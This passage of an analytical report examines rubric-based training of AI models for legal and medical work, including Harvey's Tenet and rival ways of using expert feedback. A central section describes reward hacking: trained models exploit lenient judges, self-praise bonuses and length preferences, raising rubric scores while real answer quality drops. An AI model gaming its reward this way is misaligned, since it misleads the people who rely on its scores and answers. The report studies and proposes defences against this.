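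Tenet costs slightly more to run than K3, at $5.92 per LAB task compared with $5.62. But it completes more tasks, so the cost per completed task falls from about $52 to about $30. A law firm wouldn't save quite that much, because four out of five tasks would still miss at least one criterion, and a lawyer would have to review all five to find the complete one.

### What the experts added

| | Bridgewater | Harvey's Tenet |
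|---|---|---|
| Form of feedback | Instructions, then corrected labels | Client files and detailed rubrics |
| Amount of feedback | Not disclosed | About 1,750 files and 87,500 criteria |
| Expert hours | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Source of the reward | Match with the label | Kimi K2.6's verdicts on the rubric |
| Training cost | Not disclosed | About 150 processors for two months |
| Running cost | 13.8 times lower than the best frontier model | 5% higher than the base model |
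| Main result | 78.2% to 84.7%, against a frontier model | 10.8% to 19.7%, against its own base model |

The two main results are not comparable. Bridgewater's 6.5 points are the gap between its trained model and a stronger general model with good instructions, while Harvey's 8.9 points are the change in one model, on a scale where missing a single criterion counts as failure.

The projects also save expert time in different ways. Bridgewater's investors look only at documents where the labels seem doubtful, but each correction covers one document. Harvey's lawyers have to think through a whole case before training starts, but the judge can then apply their rubric to any number of attempts. Bridgewater's approach suits quick decisions on many documents, but it would work badly for a legal memo, which has no single label that a model's answer could contradict.

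Neither company isolates what its experts contributed. Bridgewater's result depended heavily on the training recipe, and Harvey mixed the lawyers' work with synthetic and public data. Some of the improvement in legal work may not need lawyers. In a separate Harvey experiment on checking a company's documents before a takeover, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 learned from its own most thorough attempts. The share of criteria it met rose from 46.1% to 60.1%, largely because it learned to delegate more of the reading to other models. Either company could test its experts' contribution more clearly by training the same model twice, once with that contribution and once without, as Zhu's team did with the database examples.

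Almost all of these results come from the companies' own tests. Harvey itself ran Tenet on all five benchmarks in the results table. The main exception is an older Mercor test of legal work, in which Mercor ran Tenet on 100 private tasks without showing them to Harvey. Tenet roughly matched K3 on those tasks.

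## Checking whether the model learned the work or the scoring

Tenet fully met far more of Harvey's rubrics than its base model did. A score like that can rise because the model does better work or because it has learned to exploit the judge's errors, which is called reward hacking. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much reward hacking occurs when the reward comes from a rubric.

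### A weak judge and a strong one

The team trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each subject, they did one run with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%.

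Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria the judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The judge would give some wrong credits even if the model weren't hacking the scoring. Suppose a model goes from meeting 30 of 100 criteria to meeting 40, and the judge mistakenly credits 10% of unmet criteria at random. The judge will newly credit about nine criteria that the model meets and five that it doesn't, so more than a third of the new credits are wrong. The steady 15–21% could therefore be mostly ordinary marking error. The share can also rise because real progress slows, since the judge then has fewer deserved credits to add.

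Scores that the training never used give better evidence of hacking. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising almost to the end. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the stronger judge finished at 31.6%. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem, as their share of wrong new credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

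### What the judge lets through

The judges' mistakes were of the three kinds described in the section on writing criteria. The table shows how each could occur with the contract memo.

| Error | Criterion | What the memo says | Why the judge might give credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | States that the client must give written notice and that the supplier then has thirty days to fix the problem | "Send the supplier written notice." | The first half is there |
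| Treating something implied as stated | States that the late deliveries may not amount to a material breach | "Collect records of what each delay cost." | The client would need such records if the breach were in doubt |
| Accepting a related idea | States that the thirty days run from the written notice | "The supplier has thirty days from each missed delivery." | The memo mentions a thirty-day period |

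Mahmoud's team had told the judges to give no credit unless every part of a criterion was met, but credit for partly met criteria was still the largest group of mistakes. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but each kind made up nearly the same share for both models, and those shares barely changed during training. A project can learn a lot by checking a few hundred verdicts before training starts, because the kinds of mistakes in that sample are probably the ones that training will make more common.

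*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports a simple test for such mistakes. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit, deleting everything that met the criterion in question. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit to 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did.

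In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it full credit.

### A higher score and a worse answer

Even accurate marking isn't enough if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud's team had the three panel members compare the base model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the stronger judge. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse.

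| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics largely explain this pattern. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight, compared with only 8.6% for criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it met fell slightly. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

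Adding text can raise a model's average score when the rubric doesn't penalize errors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the contract rubric gives 6 points for discussing whether the supplier can blame a shortage of parts, and a 30% chance that a paragraph on the subject will misstate the contract. If no criterion covers misstatements, adding the paragraph earns 1.2 points on average. If the rubric deducts 10 points for a misstatement and the judge notices half of them, the average deduction is 1.5 points, so the model scores higher on average by leaving the paragraph out.

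The trained model's longer answers contained more false claims, but meeting more presence criteria had almost no relation to the proportion of false claims. The model seems to have made many more claims at about the same error rate as before.

The 78.4% needs some caution because the panel, when judging without a rubric, had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. Different instructions might well have produced a different winner. No physicians took part in this comparison either, and clinicians in other studies tended to prefer longer answers. The experiment does show that the same three models reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, which is a reason for concern when a rubric score is the only evidence of progress.

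### Making the reward harder to exploit

A stronger judge is the most obvious remedy, and it also reduced the damage caused by the rubric itself. Overall quality in medicine, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B was. The obstacle is cost, because a judge has to mark every answer at every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token.

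*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cheap judge but makes the rubric less predictable. At every training step, the method drops a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria. The judge scores all sixteen answers to a question against the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable. A trick such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, which satisfies "well organised" whatever the content, then raises the score only when that criterion is kept.

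Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are duplicates. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 75% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together worked better. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. For legal work, it also seems wise never to drop the criteria for fatal errors, because otherwise a memo that tells the client to terminate tomorrow would sometimes go unpenalized.

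MetaRubric requires evidence in the answer. For every criterion, the judge gives three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. The system also revises the rubric during training. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing, and it rewrites loose wording, so that "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a rewrite only if it keeps the original meaning and brings the judge closer to a reference panel on separate answers.

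A project can also look for loopholes in its rubrics before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a bad answer that gets full marks and another to repair the rubric so that the answer fails. For instance, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

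The last remedy is to stop before the damage is done, which requires a signal other than the reward. Checking every version of the model with a frontier panel is reliable but expensive. Mahmoud's team found a cheaper signal. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers were with and without the rubric in the prompt:

gap = average over tokens of [log p(token without the rubric) − log p(token with the rubric)]

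If a token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, its gap is log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. As the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it, the average gap moves towards zero. In all four main runs, the average gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping where the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping where the judge's own score peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

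The table gives the measured effect of each training remedy. The rows come from different models and tests, so results can be compared only within a row. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench, and ResearchQA consists of questions about research.

| Remedy | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | HealthBench, end of training | 27.7% | 31.6% |
| Ignoring half the criteria at each step | HealthBench-Hard, late in training | 28.2% | 30.1% |
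| Ignoring half the criteria at each step | ResearchQA, late in training | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Requiring evidence | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy only | 11.8% | 13.0% |
| Revising and reweighting criteria | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy only | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Stopping at the best step | ResearchQA | about 46% | 67.5% |

Stopping training in time matters most here. On ResearchQA, ordinary training reached 67.5% around step 200 and then lost more than 20 points, while training with half the criteria missing reached 69.8% and then lost about 16. Dropping criteria therefore mostly slows the decline, and a team that stops at the right moment needs it much less. The 67.5% somewhat overstates how well ordinary training does, though, because it was picked afterwards as the best of many measurements.

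The results for MetaRubric are less convincing. The full system scored 13.0%, but Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scored 13.3% without MetaRubric's additions. With the rubric frozen, MetaRubric did worse than ordinary GRPO (10.6%), even though it still required evidence. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so luck may explain differences of this size.

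### When the expert is the weak link

All these experiments use stronger models as the reference. In professional work the reference is usually an expert, and a model can learn to exploit an expert's weaknesses in the same way it can exploit a judge's.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a judge that gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8% to 36.1%, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4%. They tested eight combinations of judge bias and task, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it tended to begin sooner when the favoured feature was already correlated with good answers.

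Length is one such preference. Longer memos often are better at first, so a model trained on lawyers' choices would probably learn the preference early. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* chose the weaker answer 56.3% of the time when it was longer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learned from those choices would score the longer, weaker answer higher by log(56.3/43.7), or 0.25.

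Training also changes which errors are left for the expert to find. Suppose 30 of 100 memos contain a serious error and the lawyer catches 80% of them. She rejects 24 memos and approves 76, of which six are wrong. If training removes exactly the kinds of error she catches, about 8% of the new memos are still wrong, and she approves every one of them. Her catch rate falls from 80% to zero, although she is as careful as ever. If the remaining errors also make a memo more persuasive, for example by stating a doubtful point as settled, training will make them more common. A catch rate measured on the base model's work is therefore weak evidence of the catch rate on the trained model's work.

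The opposite problem arises when the model is right and the expert is wrong. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria from LAB's private test because they were unsolvable. If each belonged to a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks would have been impossible to pass, however good the model's work. The experts who reviewed these rubrics had far more time than an expert usually has to mark answers.

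As models improve, small error rates among the experts matter more. Training teaches the model an expert's consistent mistakes, so it can end up worse on those points than before. Each comparison between systems also becomes less informative. If experts prefer the better of two systems 60% of the time, about 100 comparisons are enough to distinguish that from a coin toss, but if both systems are so good that the figure falls to 52%, it takes about 2,500.

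Some professional work may already be near this point, since 23% of the second opinions in *GDPval* favoured GPT-5 on tasks that it had lost. The first experts weren't necessarily wrong, but a single verdict against a strong model is weak evidence. It makes more sense to take the points where the expert and the model disagree and have another expert check them against the contract, statute or ledger, without knowing which view came from the model.

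Machine-written critiques could help with both problems, because checking a specific objection is easier than finding it. They can also mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 memos are wrong, and an unaided lawyer rejects 12 of those and 4 of the sound ones. A model flags 16 of the wrong memos and 16 of the sound ones. If she rejects exactly the memos the model flags, she catches four more errors but rejects twelve more sound memos. The critiques help only if she verifies them, which takes some of the time they were meant to save. In its test for invented facts, Artificial Analysis has a second model try to rebut each objection, and an expert could reasonably be given both sides too. Planting known errors in some memos and supplying critiques for a random half would be an easy way to test whether this works for a particular group of experts. The experiments above don't show whether it does, because their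 graders were models.

### One model, several scores

A score also depends on conditions unrelated to what the model learned. Reported all-pass rates on LAB for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the base of Tenet, differ widely. Fireworks cites 10.8% from Vals AI, while Kimi (2026) cites 26.7% from Artificial Analysis.

| | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| K3's all-pass rate | 10.8% | 26.7% |
| Judge | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
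| Software around the model | Harvey's | Its own, with simpler instructions for model and judge |
| Help with Word, Excel and PowerPoint files | Ready-made scripts | None, only a tool for running code |
| File names | Accepts near matches, as Harvey does | Must match exactly |

Both tests have 120 private tasks, so K3 completed about 13 in one and 32 in the other. It did better on the test that gave it less help and had stricter rules for file names, which suggests that the judge or the basic software accounts for much of the gap. If a task behaves like 30 independent criteria, as LAB's results suggested earlier, an all-pass rate of 10.8% requires the model to meet 92.8% of them on average, and 26.7% requires 95.7%. A judge slightly more generous on each criterion could therefore produce the whole gap.

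Details that seem technical can also matter. Vals AI found that its judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word files, so they couldn't properly grade edits to contracts. After this and other fixes, with a corrected set of tasks and some software changes, K3 scored 12.9% in November, compared with 14.9% in Mercor's own run.

The set-up affects each model's score differently. K3 scored almost twice as high as Claude Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis's test (26.7% to 14.2%) but only half a percentage point higher in Mercor's (14.9% to 14.4%). On Mercor's other benchmark, APEX-Agents, Harvey found that its own software raised Fable 5's score by 7.7% and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2%.

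Rankings can also reverse. Meta's Wonder Full beats GPT-6.2 Astra 23.3% to 16.3% at Vals AI. In Artificial Analysis's current version, which gives no credit for work with a serious invention, Astra at its highest setting leads 15.0% to 13.1%. Wonder Full averages 0.62 serious inventions per task and Astra 0.06, so the added check probably explains much of the reversal. K3's 26.7% comes from the older version without that check. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that K3's hallucination rate on a separate test of factual knowledge was 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor. That test doesn't involve client files, but the result is a reason to expect K3 to score lower under the new rules.

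These differences make Tenet's gain harder to interpret. Tenet's 19.7% is well above K3's 10.8% at Vals AI but well below K3's 26.7% at Artificial Analysis, and the second comparison would suggest that two months of training had made the model worse. A tester could separate the causes by running K3 and Tenet in both kinds of software and having both sets of judges mark all the results. Re-marking finished work takes little extra work, because the models don't have to do the tasks again.

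### A checklist for testing a trained model

1. **Test the judge before training.** Take 100 answers that earned credit, delete the content that earned it, and have the judge mark them again. If most of the credits survive, change the judge or rewrite the criteria.
2. **Attack the rubric.** Ask a lawyer, and a model, to write the worst memo that still gets full marks. Add a criterion for whatever is wrong with it.
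3. **Keep a second judge out of training.** Choose one from another company, have it mark separate tasks every 20 to 25 steps, and keep the version of the model that it scores highest. Use fresh tasks for the final result, or the choice of version will flatter it.
4. **Run the base model and the trained model under identical conditions.** Use the same software, tools, time limits and judges for both, and publish these with the score.
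5. **Have several judges mark the same finished work.** If the trained model wins under only one of them, the gain may belong to that judge.
6. **Count what the rubric ignores.** Compare the length of the answers, the number of factual claims and the number of claims that the client's file doesn't support.
7. **Arrange a blind review by experts who did not write the rubrics.** Show them work from the base model and the trained model in random order, without the rubric or the models' names. Ask which they would rather send to a client, and ask separately about accuracy. With 100 independent pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and with 400 it is about five. Report pairs of similar length separately.
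8. **Measure what those experts miss.** Plant known errors in some of the trained model's work, including errors that sound convincing, and give a second group more time and full access to the sources.
9. **Use someone else's tasks.** A gain on work that another organisation designed and marks in its own format is hard to get by learning the habits of one rubric or one judge.

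## Replacing experts with machine-made criteria and judges

An expert who trains a model through a rubric writes the criteria, applies them to answers and decides which of them matter most. For the contract memo, she writes "states the thirty-day notice period", checks whether a memo states it, and knows that leaving it out is worse than running over 800 words. Models can now write many of the criteria and do most of the grading, but the evidence that they can decide which criteria matter most is much weaker.

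### Rubrics that models write

In 2025 experiments, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write them for about as many science questions. For each question, the rubric-writing model was given a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The small model being trained then answered every question sixteen times, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers.

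One question asks how much bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula and 5 for recommending about 150. The formula is general knowledge, but the model took the 150, a clinical judgement, from the reference answer.

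Gunjal's team compared machine and human rubrics by training the same small model with different rewards on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
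| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The machine rubrics written from reference answers did as well as the physicians' own, even though physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test. The 1.1-point difference could easily be luck. However, HealthBench's reference answers come from physicians, so an expert had still answered each question. Machine rubrics written without those answers scored about four points lower.

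Expert answers were far more useful as material for rubrics than as examples to copy, since training the model to imitate them gave only 20.4%. The answers didn't have to be outstanding, either. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly under the benchmark's own physician-written rubrics. A law firm with an archive of finished memos may therefore already have the material for thousands of rubrics, if its clients allow that use.

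A better model can partly make up for the lack of reference answers. In a similar experiment, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without them led to a score of 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. GPT-4o is now old, so current models might well close the gap on this test.

The test is fairly easy to do well on, though. The model being trained was small and had a lot of room to improve, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. Since that judge is too lenient, some of the gains may be smaller than they look.

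### Expert and machine rubrics on the same tasks

Machine rubrics do much worse when the weaker answer looks better. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers to general requests, such as coding and science questions. It selected difficult pairs, including some where the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote a short rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Judges then had to pick the answer that people preferred.

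| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing interest rate. The machine rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes a rate of 3% over one that asks. A model that can calculate compound interest can surely recognise that it needs a rate, but it didn't include this in the rubric.

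Five methods of writing rubrics by machine recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they added matched nothing in the human rubrics. Generating more rubrics didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time using just two randomly picked human criteria, compared with 58.0% using its own full rubric.

Gaps this large probably wouldn't appear on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs of answers that mislead judges. The rubric writers may also have shared the tastes of the people who chose between the answers.

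Tkachenko and colleagues, at the expert-data supplier Handshake AI, tested a more elaborate method on professional work. Their software drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then writes bad answers that the rubric might miss, adds criteria to catch them, and removes criteria that the weak model meets more often than the strong one. The team ranked eight other models' answers to each task under the machine rubric and under the expert rubric. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 on 656 law and finance tasks from PRBench, and 0.43 across four benchmarks.

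A correlation of 0.52 means that the two rubrics put roughly two out of three pairs of answers in the same order, where chance would give one in two. On PRBench the software also had an expert's step-by-step reasoning to work from. But it is unclear how closely two experts' rubrics would agree. If two lawyers' rubrics for the same task would correlate at only 0.6, then 0.52 is very good. Anyone using such a figure would need a second expert to write rubrics for a few of the tasks, to estimate that agreement.

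These results can be reconciled with Gunjal's. A small model's sixteen attempts often differ on obvious points, such as whether they mention the right treatment, so a rough rubric can rank them. Stronger models mostly get the obvious points right and differ on finer ones, which machine rubrics are more likely to miss. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that criteria written by a 14-billion-parameter model captured the general intent of physicians' rubrics but missed their detailed clinical points. If this explanation is right, expert criteria would become more valuable as the model being trained improves.

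### Finding criteria and choosing among them

In legal work, models find most of the right criteria but have trouble telling them from the rest. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) used four due-diligence tasks from Harvey's LAB, each with 58 to 73 criteria written by senior lawyers. A single rubric from GPT-5.6 Sol covered about 78% of the lawyers' criteria.

They then had the same model search the documents in several ways. It went through contracts clause by clause, followed people and companies from one document to another, and checked whether the analysis should mention each stated fact. This produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which covered 88% of the lawyers' criteria. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points to the coverage, while generating more criteria in the same ways added at most 1.5.

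A judge can't sensibly apply 400 criteria, many of them trivial, to every answer. When software picked the top 60, they covered only 35% of the lawyers' criteria. Someone who already knew the lawyers' rubric could have picked 60 from the same list that matched the 88% that the full list covered. Pruning the list with a language model made it worse overall because the model removed useful criteria.

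The software may be partly responsible, because it favoured criteria that resembled many others on the list and so probably chose many near-duplicates. Writing a single rubric also involves selection, since the model includes some criteria and leaves out others. If the rubric that covered 78% was fairly short, GPT-5.6 is much better at choosing criteria than the software. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only four tasks and a model judged which criteria matched.

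Even so, the result suggests a way to use less of a lawyer's time. The lists averaged 390 candidate criteria, so at ten seconds per candidate she could review a list in 65 minutes. Writing 60 criteria from scratch at three minutes each would take three hours. She should note her most important points before she sees the list, or she may overlook whatever the model left out.

### Applying the criteria

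Models are strongest at grading, where several agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that using a task-specific rubric increases agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else. It adds that checks on automatic graders are often limited.

A good rubric also makes cheaper judges usable. In Gunjal's experiments, rubrics helped small judges most at telling better answers from worse ones.

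But even with human rubrics, the best judges in *RubricBench* reached only about 85%. Some of the remaining errors came from judges that identified a failure but didn't count it against the answer. In one case, a programmer needed a complete replacement for a function that spaces out planets. The judge noted that one answer didn't contain the whole function, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Having a program add up separate verdicts would prevent this mistake, but judges could still give generous verdicts that models learn to exploit, so an expert still has to check a sample of the marking.

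### Making a little expert time go further

An expert can also grade a small sample once and let a model turn her reasons into a rubric. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard. They trained a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds the right documents:

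1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explain each grade.
2. The team turns the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the question's meaning (0.35) and its important names (0.25).
3. A judge scores rewrites with these criteria. The rubric goes into training only if the scores separate good rewrites from bad ones and rank them as the experts did.
4. The model trains on a blend of the rubric score and a program's score for the documents found.

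| Training reward | Answer among the first three documents | Groups of attempts with any difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training, original question | 71.9% | – |
| Hit or miss | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Program's graded score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded score and experts' rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts in the same group, so the model learned nothing from most attempts under the hit-or-miss reward. The program's graded score largely fixed this without experts, but the model still did no better than with the original questions. The rubric added about two points. Three versions that weighted the rubric differently gave similar gains, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

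It's less clear that the gain required experts. The test used Natural Questions, a public collection of general questions, and a model could have come up with advice like "keep the important names" on its own. The comparison didn't include a reward based on a rubric that a model had written without experts.

The check before training is the most useful part of the method for other projects, but it needs enough examples, none of them used to write the rubric. If a rubric picks the better of two memos in 20 out of 25 pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 64% to 96%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 72% to 88%.

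Another approach is to reuse criteria that experts have already written. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, took physicians' criteria for HealthBench tasks involving health data and grouped those with similar meanings. For example, "Doesn't invent laboratory results" and "reports the patient's details accurately" both became part of a criterion about staying faithful to the evidence. Experts then revised the groups, leaving 29 general criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments of criteria to groups and reached a kappa of 0.9.

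For each new request, a model rates the relevance of every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones. Training on these selected criteria beat training on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the request alone, and was competitive with training on the physicians' original rubrics. It also gave the best results on a separate Chinese medical benchmark. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 34.5% with the selection step, but only 5.1% when all 29 criteria applied to every request. This fits Gunjal's finding that one generic list works poorly.

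A law firm could build a similar library from its old rubrics, with entries such as "states every deadline and when it starts". The library would save experts from writing the same point hundreds of times. But it would contain only points that experts had already made, and Health-SCORE started with thousands of criteria written by physicians.

### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. An experienced lawyer may also sense that a memo would alarm a client, or that a clause will cause trouble, before she can point to anything wrong. If much of her skill is like this, no rubric can capture it. A model trained on published text would lack it too, because the writers couldn't put it into words either.

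If this argument is right, it counts against rubrics written by experts as well as by machines. It would be a reason to prefer labels, comparisons and corrections, which record an expert's decisions even when she can't explain them. A model trained on these decisions can learn patterns that nobody has described.

The evidence suggests that unspoken knowledge exists but explains less of the gap than its defenders might expect. At Bridgewater, training on the investors' labels added some accuracy, but much less than their written instructions had. The missing criteria in *RubricBench*, such as "Ask for the interest rate", were easy to state, and the annotators did state them. Much of what experts add in these studies is knowing which ordinary point matters in a particular case.

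Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to recover unwritten standards from the comments reviewers leave in the margins of documents. Their software infers a rubric from past comments, uses it to predict comments on other documents, and revises it where the predictions are wrong. Across nine tasks, the average score for how well the predictions matched the real comments rose from 2.9 to 4.9 out of 10.

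On seven of those tasks, the researchers had generated the comments from existing rubrics, so the standard was already written down. Scores on these tasks rose by about 2.4 points on average. On the two tasks with real reviewers, the score rose only from 3.0 to 3.4 for research proposals and from 8.0 to 8.7 for essays. The smaller gains could mean that reviewers rely on things they don't write down, but inconsistent reviewers would produce the same result. The essay score also had little room to rise.

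A project could test the argument more directly by having a lawyer choose between pairs of memos of similar length and repeat some of the choices weeks later. Researchers would then try to predict her choices on new pairs, once with the best criteria she can write after several attempts and once with a model trained on her earlier choices. Suppose she repeats her own choice 90% of the time. If her written criteria predict 89% of her choices, she has put nearly all of her judgment into words, and the argument fails for this task. If the criteria stay at 75% however often she revises them, while the trained model reaches 85%, the argument has strong support.

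### The case that general models already know enough

The opposing view is that general models have already learned most professional norms from their training data. That data includes textbooks, court judgments, accounting standards and a great many contracts, which probably contain more of a profession's habits than any one expert could list. GPT-5.6 produced most of the senior lawyers' criteria in one attempt, which supports this view. So does Gunjal's finding that rubrics GPT-4o wrote without any reference answers trained a model almost as well as physicians' rubrics did. Models can also learn unspoken knowledge from finished work. For example, a model can learn that a clause is standard from the thousands of contracts that include it, even though a lawyer may be unable to explain why the clause feels safe.

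This view is probably right about widely shared, published norms, and it will become more convincing as models improve. GPT-5.1, which wrote the rubrics for *Rubricon*, dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. But a model can fail to apply a norm it has learned when it's needed, as the savings question shows. It also can't have learned a standard that was never public, such as how much risk a particular client accepts or which small listings don't interest a particular fund. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review machine-written rubrics. Their employer has a commercial interest in that advice, but their own correlations support it.

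### What to buy from experts, and how to test it first

| Job | What a model can supply | What is still worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible criteria | Most of them, if it has the documents | A few essential points, written before the expert sees the list |
| Choosing and weighting criteria | A rough first attempt | Decisions on what to keep and which errors are fatal |
| Marking answers | Nearly all of it | Checks on a sample, especially of surprising scores |
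| Applying private standards | Very little without examples | Labels, corrections, comments and finished work |
| Settling disputed points | The arguments on each side | Evidence of what courts, auditors or clients would accept |

Before paying for thousands of expert rubrics, a project can test whether they would beat machine-written ones. The test uses 20 typical tasks, each with five pairs of good answers matched for length. Two lawyers choose the better answer in each pair without seeing a rubric. A third lawyer, who hasn't seen the answers, writes the two most important criteria for each task. One judge then scores all the answers twice, first with the machine's rubric and then with the lawyer's two criteria added and given most of the weight.

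If each choice takes five minutes and each pair of criteria takes ten, the test needs about 20 hours of lawyers' time. At $125 an hour, that is $2,500, less than 1% of the lower estimate of what Harvey's rubrics cost. If the firm already has finished memos, trying the machine's rubric with and without one as a reference adds almost nothing to the cost.

The comparison should use only the pairs on which the two lawyers agree, and measure which rubric picks their choice more often. Suppose they agree on 80 pairs, and the two rubrics pick different answers in 30 of those. If the rubric with the lawyer's criteria is right in 23 of the 30, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and buying more expert criteria makes sense. If the split is 16 to 14, any benefit is too small for this test to detect. The project should then spend its money on checking the judge, or on collecting labels and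 corrections for standards that the model has never seen.

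## Copying another company's expert feedback

Suppose a company runs that 20-hour test, finds that expert criteria are worth buying, and pays contracts lawyers to write several thousand rubrics. A rival's most obvious way to get equally useful feedback is to hire the same kind of lawyer.

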